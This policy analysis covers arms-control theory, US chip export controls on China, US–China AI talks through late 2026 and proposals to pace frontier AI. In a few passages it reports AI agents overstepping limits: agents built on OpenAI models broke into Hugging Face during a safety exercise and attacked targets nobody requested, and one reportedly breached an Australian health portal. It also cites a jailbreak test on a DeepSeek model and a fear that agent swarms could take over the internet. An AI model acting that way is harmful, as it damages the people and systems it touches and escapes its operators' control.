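Vaynman and Volpe's dataset covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. Five technologies changed category over time, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored the technology and studied what had made an agreement easier or harder to design.

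| Type of technology | Examples | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Warships, aircraft, artillery | 16 | 16 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Nuclear and chemical technology | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | Cyber weapons, recent drones, later satellites | 5 | 1 |

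Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. None counts against it.

The totals support distinguishability much better than integration. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but only four of the 11 where it was hard. Integration matters most for those 11, where the split was three out of six against one out of five. If the four agreements had been spread randomly across the 11 episodes, a split at least this favourable to the theory would have occurred about 35% of the time.

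One coding decision could change this result. Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have the same scores, with few military uses, many civilian ones, and difficulty telling the two apart, but Vaynman and Volpe put only biological technology in the dead zone. If chemical technology were added, the dead zone would have two agreements in six episodes, against two in five for the other group, which is almost no difference. If biological technology were removed instead, the dead zone would have no agreements in four episodes, against four in seven, and the evidence would support the theory more strongly than it does now.

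Counting agreements is a crude test, however, because the theory also predicts what kind of agreement states will reach and what will get in their way. The one dead-zone agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no system for checking compliance, much as the theory suggests. The case studies also contain evidence that the totals leave out, such as why the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964. American intelligence had already located the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the civilian and military programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971 Soviet missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. American analysts could now tell them apart, and their government stopped demanding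 inspections.

Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the same change to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped but argue that the rockets themselves had become easier to distinguish. These two developments happened at about the same time, while the Soviet Union was also catching up in the number of missiles, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

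Governments also have some control over how easily a technology's military uses can be told apart from its civilian ones. They moved missiles into silos, for example, and a leading state that wants limits could similarly keep its military work separate from its civilian work. A more drastic option is to ban the civilian version too. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers between the world wars could in principle have banned motor vehicles, which would have made mechanised armies easier to limit but would have done too much damage to their economies. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed the same method for uranium enrichment.

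Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology is in the dead zone. The 2015 hacking accord did this by prohibiting one kind of theft without restricting either country's hacking tools. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

### What the comparison leaves out about leaders

The data do not record which state was ahead. They combine limits between equals, export controls, and limits that victors imposed on defeated countries. The only agreements on airships, railcars and torpedoes were imposed by victors, so they show what a state can demand after winning a war.

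An episode also counts as having an agreement if states limited the technology only once in a century, even if the agreement did not last. The 1922 limits on warships count, although Japan later left the treaty. The data can therefore help predict whether states will sign an agreement, but not whether one state will bind another.

Vaynman and Volpe think the common view that rivals negotiate only when they are roughly equal may be right. They observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. But they expect that even between equals, long-range missiles would be much easier to limit than cyber weapons. If so, a lead has limited value in the dead zone, because it may make a rival more willing to sign but does not help the leader tell a weapons laboratory from a civilian one.

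### How rare arms control is

Coe and Vaynman base their claim that arms control is rare on how much states spend on arms, not on a count of agreements. The world's armed forces cost about $2.7 trillion in 2016, or 2.2% of global output. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the three settings they study (Iraq and the United States after 1990, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers) account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

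They infer from this that fear of exposing secrets could explain a substantial share of all failures to limit arms. The 40% shows that the rivalries they studied were very expensive, but not how much of the spending an agreement would have prevented, or how often the same fear mattered in the cheaper rivalries that make up the other 60%.

The comparison within the interwar period is more informative, because the governments were the same and only the weapons differed. The powers limited large warships, which were hard to hide, but not air forces, which were hard to tell apart from civil aviation. Inspections might have helped, but in 1932 the British Admiralty warned that they could reveal how low some of its stocks had fallen. Ministers also feared that France would conclude that Britain could not keep its promise to help against a German attack. A leading state may refuse inspection to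 hide that it is weaker than it looks.

Vaynman's dataset in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) contains about 225 agreements since 1713. That is fewer than one a year, but somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Whether such agreements are rare depends on how many opportunities states had to make them. Two hundred countries form 19,900 pairs, but most of those pairs have no military competition to limit.

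Vaynman focuses mainly on timing, arguing that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure of its intentions. A government that is 90% certain its adversary would cheat will not bother to negotiate, but if a new leader or mass protests reduce that to nearer 50%, it may take a chance on a deal with strict monitoring. Her main example is the INF Treaty, since Moscow and Washington each had reason to wonder whether the other's politics were changing. Uncertainty can also lead friendly states to write down limits they had observed informally, usually with lighter monitoring.

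If this is right, a leader may do better to wait for a change in the rival's politics than for a larger lead. But a change of leadership can also end an agreement that the previous leaders accepted, as it did in Japan.

### Separating a treaty's effect from its membership

Studies of whether treaties work face a further problem, because governments choose which treaties to join. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and four of them join a treaty, along with 76 of the other 80. If the treaty has no effect, and half of the countries that want weapons start a programme whether or not they joined, then two of the 80 members (2.5%) and eight of the 20 non-members (40%) will start one. Comparing these rates would make the treaty appear to reduce proliferation greatly, even though the difference comes entirely from which countries joined.

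Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the NPT. They used countries' records with other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept such commitments, and adjusted for that when comparing NPT members with non-members. They still found that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

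This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but a government that joins nearly every treaty might still want nuclear weapons because of one enemy. Outside pressure can also lead a country both to join the NPT and to stop its weapons programme. South Korea, for example, ratified the NPT and then gave up its reprocessing plant under foreign pressure. A statistical estimate of the treaty's effect could easily include some of the effect of that pressure.

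Fuhrmann and Lupu's result applies to countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The leading nuclear powers made no such promise, so the study cannot show whether a treaty would restrain a leader or a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

### Why a lead is hard to measure

To test the value of a lead directly, researchers would first have to measure it. Vaynman measures the balance of power using rankings from CINC, a standard index of national power that combines population, steel production, energy use and the size of the armed forces. The index is useful for comparing countries over two centuries, but it leaves out nuclear weapons, so it would not reflect the American monopoly of 1946. It would not reflect a lead in AI either.

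A state can also be ahead in one respect and behind in another, as the United States and the Soviet Union both were in 1972. Negotiators act on how long they expect a lead to last, which may differ from how long it lasts. A dataset built from the dates of the first atomic tests would show a short American lead, although many American officials expected a long one.

Even with a good measure, researchers would have few cases to study, because serious attempts by a leader to limit a capable rival are uncommon. If they classified each negotiation by whether the lead was large, whether the technology was easy to distinguish, whether it had many uses, and whether the leader offered a real concession, they would have 16 combinations, and many of these would contain one case or none.

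Some of the most useful cases would be missing, because a leader that expects a refusal or prefers to keep its advantage may never make an offer. For example, the United States did not propose a halt to multiple-warhead tests in 1968, so there is no Soviet answer to record.

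## Chip controls and the US–China talks on AI

Vaynman and Volpe knew of no international agreement that limits microprocessors, and the United States has not tried to negotiate one with China. Instead, it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. The two governments have also begun to discuss the dangers of AI. By the end of November 2026 they had made four commitments, none of which limits the AI systems either country can develop.

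### Where the chokepoints are

Developers train large AI models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable ones, mostly with American design software. But Nvidia has no chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the leading chips.

TSMC prints circuits onto discs of silicon with light, one layer at a time, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, at 193 nanometres. The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. A factory without EUV can still print fairly fine circuits by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, gets its best chips this way.

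Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking and nearly all the machines that coat silicon wafers with them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor and supplies it with data. American companies make many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect each layer of a chip.

Each of these steps has few suppliers because a newcomer would have to spend years learning to do it and would then have only a few customers. ASML needed about two decades to turn EUV into a commercial product, and its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, gave up on it. Anthropic argues that China cannot challenge American leadership in chips without EUV machines and large-scale production of high-bandwidth memory.

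The United States needs help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep advanced chips scarce. They are a much smaller group than the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who failed to stop encryption from spreading. All four rely on American military support, so they are clients of the United States rather than rivals.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. The rules also covered chips that foreign factories made with American tools or software, which in practice meant almost every advanced chip. TSMC therefore needed a licence to make such chips for Chinese designers.

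At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia cut the data rate of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. The company designed to the limit, as navies had done when they built 10,000-ton cruisers in the 1920s.

A year later the Commerce Department dropped the data rate and relied mainly on processing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under the new rule, scores about 2,400.

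The controls on equipment depended on allies. The Dutch government had kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict more equipment. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for more advanced DUV machines in September. Chinese factories bought heavily before and after the deadlines, and in early 2024 they accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to its own controls.

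President Trump has been more willing to bargain over the controls. His administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return, the US government asked for 25% of the revenue but no limits on Chinese AI. The Commerce Department issued the licensing rule the next month.

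### Renting chips abroad

Until late 2026 the controls restricted where chips could go but not who could use them remotely. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a Southeast Asian data centre, as NDTV reported in September. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

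On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced restrictions on this remote access. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for certain data-centre access, equivalent to about 760 H200s. It covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in one of a group of countries that includes China. Without the test for parent companies, a Chinese company could rent access through a subsidiary in Singapore.

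If the Institute for Progress is right, closing both routes completely would leave China with about 40% less compute and increase the American advantage by about two-thirds. Complete closure is unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told NDTV that enforcement would mean monitoring data centres in several countries, and that success would be "a matter of degrees and effort".

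Rented compute could have been a better bargaining tool than exported chips, because a data centre's operator can cut off a customer at once. The United States restricted access without asking China to accept any limit on AI. It could have let Chinese companies keep renting as long as their government kept to such a limit, and suspended access after a breach.

Allied support for further controls is also uncertain. UA.News' *China to engage both US parties in Congress* reports that Congress plans to use the annual defence bill to track licensed chips and close the cloud loophole. Congress is also considering a bill that could make ASML stop supplying and servicing equipment in China, according to UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*. Elbalad News' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the Dutch foreign minister said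 export controls were his country's own decision and the ASML bill should not pass. The Netherlands depends on American protection but would bear much of the bill's cost.

### The compute gap and the model gap

The American lead looks very large if one counts chips and much smaller if one compares AI models.

Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. This comparison leaves out chips from Google and Amazon on the American side, and imported, smuggled and rented chips on the Chinese side. Anthropic also cites a study of the compute that each country's AI developers could use, which puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1. That figure is a forecast that assumes the United States tightens its restrictions.

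Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. The US government has an interest too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was defending the administration's policy when he said China was "probably many years behind" in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Anthropic estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by "at least several months" and acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that has done paid work for OpenAI but sells no rival model, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

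If the compute that goes into the best models grows four- or fivefold a year, as it did for most of the past decade, an 11-fold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of roughly 18 to 21 months. Chinese models trail by less than that, and their developers can make up some of the difference with good research, published methods and rented chips.

Chinese companies can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of sending nearly 300,000 user requests to its model Claude and passing off the results as Moonshot's own, according to NDTV. China called the recent American accusations groundless. Distillation would help explain why the gap between American and Chinese models is small, but outsiders cannot easily check how much it contributes.

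The small gap between US and Chinese models makes China difficult to bind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported. In the two-period bargaining example, a rival with that belief refused to freeze the leader's advantage. A widening compute gap could eventually change China's mind, but only if the model gap widened too.

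### What China can withhold

China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for missiles, drones and electric motors. It refines about 90% of the world's supply, and in 2025 it restricted exports during a trade war with the United States. NDTV credits the restrictions with pushing Trump to retreat from three-digit tariffs and stopping a rule that would have greatly increased the number of Chinese companies under US sanctions. In a truce that autumn, China guaranteed supplies of rare earths in return for lower tariffs.

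China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. It suspended the ban under the truce.

These restrictions have made Washington more careful about its own restrictions. By September 2026 the administration had still not taken tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia or sanctioned Chinese companies for distillation. Chan told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because of rare earths, and that American data centres relied on many Chinese components.

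China is also extending its controls to AI itself. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, describes an October proposal to ban or require licences for exports of 23 AI technologies. Exporters would need a licence for some AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and could not export models trained on what the government considers "core data". Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that China had tightened controls on drone part exports to the United States in August, in response to other American restrictions.

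China has also bought few H200s. Bessent told CNBC that there was a "paucity of orders" as China tried to develop its own chips. Chinese companies do want the chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The Chinese government seems willing to accept slower progress now to become less vulnerable to American pressure later. Chinese companies may also have found the H200 less attractive because they could rent better chips abroad, in which case the November rule could increase orders.

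### What the two governments have agreed

| Commitment | Whether it is in writing | Whether the other side can check it | Whether it limits AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | Yes, in statements after the meeting | No | No |
| A dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Yes, in both governments' announcements | Yes, by attending the meetings | No |
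| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September 2026) | Yes, but without published operating rules | Partly, because neither side can be sure that the other reports everything | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations (November 2026) | No | No | No |

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi committed to keeping humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons (*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, volny.centrum.cz). They gave up little, because neither government was likely to want a computer to make that decision.

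Trump and Xi met three times between May and the end of November 2026. Shortly before their September summit, American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The Trump administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence", calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

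Both governments also confirmed that they would set up the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments' public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what will happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, breaking into websites in either country.

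On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen the day before that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This latest commitment is the hardest to assess because, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found, no written statement from the talks included it. The leaders did put other subjects in writing. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) mentions a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders on nuclear risk reduction.

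The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Xinhua report did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it.

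How strict the commitment would be depends on how the two sides define human involvement. If a commander has to approve every strike, the rule would constrain armed forces that want to use AI to act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has this aim. If approving a whole operation at the start is enough, neither side would have to change much. China's spoken promise on missiles in 1988 was similarly vague.

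### Whether chips bought these commitments

There is little sign that the United States offered to relax its chip controls in return for these commitments, as it probably would have if it had used chips to obtain them. The Biden administration tightened the controls about two weeks after the nuclear statement, and the Trump administration announced its rule on rented compute three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement.

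Washington has used chip exports in other bargains. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of H20 sales to a deal for Chinese rare-earth magnets. The H200 licences were meant to bring in revenue. Once Washington has allowed sales of a chip in exchange for magnets or revenue, it can no longer offer those sales to China as a reward for accepting limits on AI.

The controls might have helped indirectly, by keeping China behind and making it more anxious to talk. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst's reaction to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws. The analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. A government that feels this exposed has a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to catch up first.

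The US–China talks on AI give little support to the idea that a larger US lead makes China more cooperative. The United States had a comfortable lead when the two governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, according to NDTV, and those talks produced no joint commitment. By September 2026 the gap was smaller and the two governments agreed on more. This comparison is only weak evidence, because the United States had changed presidents and AI had become much more dangerous.

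Shared fear better explains what the September agreement covers. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. VOA cites both incidents in explaining why the two governments might want a channel. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These dangers threaten both countries whichever is ahead, so neither needs a concession to discuss them.

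Trade bargaining helps explain the timing and the choice of negotiators. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the trade talks, also chaired the first AI session, and that their teams prepared the next one through the trade-consultation system. Both presidents wanted to preserve the truce. According to The Straits Times, Xi would prefer stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027. There is no good evidence that either side exchanged tariff concessions for a promise about AI.

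Fear and trade together are a more convincing explanation than chip leverage. But these commitments would be weak evidence about leverage either way, because China could accept them without giving up anything it wanted. The United States would have to ask China to stop doing something valuable in return for access to chips to test whether chips provide leverage over AI development.

### What Beijing wants

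China's foreign ministry wants relations based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar at Fudan University, told NDTV that in return for cooperation China would like the United States to remove "containment measures", such as export controls and its blacklists of Chinese companies. He also said that a dialogue on sensitive technical issues required political trust first.

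Accepting this in full would mean giving up the controls before China had accepted any limit. Washington could instead offer to relax them in stages as China accepted limits and kept to them. Beijing's response would show whether it would accept limits in exchange for access to chips or only wants the controls gone. The United States has not publicly made such an offer.

American officials have tried to reassure China about their aims. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said on 1 December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times. He also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Such assurances are hard for Beijing to believe while the list of controls grows.

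Neither government has shown much interest in limiting frontier development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he had more modest aims for the talks: a channel for the two governments to notify each other of risks and an exchange of standards for testing models.

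Prominent Chinese advisers also rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, responding to new calls for caution from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development came first and that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Their remarks, reported in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, leave room for cooperation on safety, and the new channel could carry the incident reports Gong proposed.

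### Since the Shenzhen meeting

China has so far answered the rule on rented compute mostly with warnings. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to 27 January 2027, while keeping a separate ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*. Letting the suspension expire would have been a simple way to retaliate.

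Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move on chips went further. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry complained again about the remote-access rule, and about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*). China has restrained its response partly to protect the wider trade truce, which expires on 10 January.

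UDN reported that the next AI dialogue would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced any results from it by 5 December. On that day Trump said Xi would attend the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). It would be their fourth meeting of the year and would take place less than four weeks before the truce runs out.

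## Proposals for an agreement to limit frontier AI

The commitments that Washington and Beijing have made since 2024 leave both free to build the most capable AI systems they can. Several people outside the two governments have proposed agreements that would limit this. In 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean moderating when a country, or the world, develops AI above a specified level of capability. The proposals differ over what China should get for accepting such a limit, and some people think the United States should not ask for a limit at all.

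### Leading before negotiating

Anthropic argues on safety grounds that the United States should build a lead over China before seeking an agreement. When American and Chinese developers are close together, it says, companies release models without proper precautions and governments put off regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. US government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when they used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, the United States would have time to take more care, and Anthropic expects the country would also gain "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

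For this to work, the United States has to build the lead, keep it, and use it to get China to cooperate. Anthropic explains the first two steps in detail. It wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, the renting of restricted chips abroad, and distillation. It expects the lead to grow afterwards, because developers with more chips can run more experiments and will use better models to build their successors. Anthropic says much less about cooperation. It supports talks with Chinese AI experts, but names no concession the United States would make in return for limits, and no limit the United States would accept itself.

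Some people who don't sell AI models take a similar view. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by authors from the Institute for Progress, recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. It also recommends faster work on technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, also calls for a slowdown. It gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

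He proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its competitors decide. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

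Amodei would keep restricting China's supplies throughout. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants policymakers to avoid selling China advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, so that democracies keep a lead "as large as possible". He is therefore proposing that China slow its own development while the United States slows it further from outside.

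### How much time a lead can buy

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical commentary, Amodei also argues that democracies acting alone can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

If a leader slows down while its rivals do not, the total delay it can accept before they catch up equals the lead it started with, however gently it slows. If American companies are 12 months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the gap closes by half a month every month and lasts 24 months. In that time the American companies make 12 months of progress, 12 months less than they would have made at full speed. If they cut their pace by only a quarter, the lead lasts 48 months, but the total delay is still 12 months.

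Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of the American lead averaged seven months, so by his own rule the United States could not take that much time without Chinese cooperation. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be just enough. The shortfall helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown with tighter controls, which many people treat as opposites.

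The United States cannot use the same months of its lead both to make AI safer and to bargain with China. If it uses the whole lead for safety, it will have none left when it negotiates. Saving the lead for bargaining would require its companies to keep racing in the meantime, which Amodei considers too dangerous.

The rule may also be too strict, because it assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Anthropic says Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models. If so, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy. If each month of American delay slowed China by a third of a month, a seven-month lead would last through ten and a half months of delay. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to rely on it.

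### Replies to Anthropic and Amodei

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded two days after Amodei's essay appeared, saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and calling for open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". A Western outlet, The Decoder, had already used that phrase in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, about an essay Amodei had published in June that proposed an alliance of democracies protected by export controls.

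The foreign ministry did not say whether China would slow down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, described the problem from Beijing's point of view. If the United States wants China's help with safety at the frontier while restricting the chips needed to reach it, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes her and also reports an essay by Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security. Chen warned that foreign AI could now find software flaws at scale and endanger China's infrastructure. Anthropic might see his alarm as a first source of leverage over China. But he also accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and tighter controls would strengthen that complaint.

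Anthropic also stands to profit from the policy it recommends. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. It is preparing to go public and advertises a potential market of $30 trillion. Chip controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and an agreed limit on the rate of progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. A slowdown could also cost Anthropic revenue, so its financial interest does not explain everything it proposes. Karpf agrees with Amodei that an unregulated race is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself.

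The more serious objection is that seeking dominance makes the rival race harder. Bauschard argues that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This fits Fearon's account of preventive war, with China as the declining state. Anthropic, by contrast, holds that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression.

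So far China has reacted to the controls by investing in its own chips and retaliating through trade, which fits the milder version of the objection. There is no sign that it is preparing a war over AI. But it has never faced a lead as large as the one Anthropic wants, so its restraint is limited reassurance.

Hostile language may also make a deal harder for democracies to accept. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. He acknowledges that the study did not test political leaders. He would rather governments start with what both sides could lose, as they did in Cold War missile talks. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that democracies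 cannot govern a global risk alone, and suggests giving a broader body the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

### Threatening supply to get a mutual deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Anthropic's position has a weakness, which is that China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The article therefore proposes that the United States be prepared to threaten "throttling", or choking off what Chinese developers need, to get a deal that limits both countries.

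Salib and Goldstein differ from Anthropic on the purpose of the pressure. Anthropic wants to restrict supplies to stay ahead, and hopes this will make talks go better. Salib and Goldstein would use restriction as a threat, which implies that the United States would lift it once China accepted the deal. A deal that rules out permanent second place for China also has to leave it a way to catch up, so the United States would be giving up part of its future position.

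The two-period bargaining example shows when such a threat would work. Suppose the rival expects to be ahead by period two, so that a race would split the prize 60/40 in its favor. After the costs of racing, the rival would get 50 and the leader 30, so the rival would refuse a deal that offered it 45. Now suppose the leader can throttle the rival and return the split to 80/20 in the leader's favor. The rival would then get only 10 by racing, so it would be better off accepting 45.

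The leader would get 55 from the deal, 30 from an ordinary race, and 70 from a throttled race before subtracting what it loses by throttling the rival. If that loss is less than 15, the leader does better by throttling than by keeping the deal, so the rival will expect to be throttled whatever it signs. If the loss is more than 40, the leader does worse by throttling than in an ordinary race, so the threat is not credible. The rival can believe both the threat and the promise to withdraw it only if the loss is between 15 and 40.

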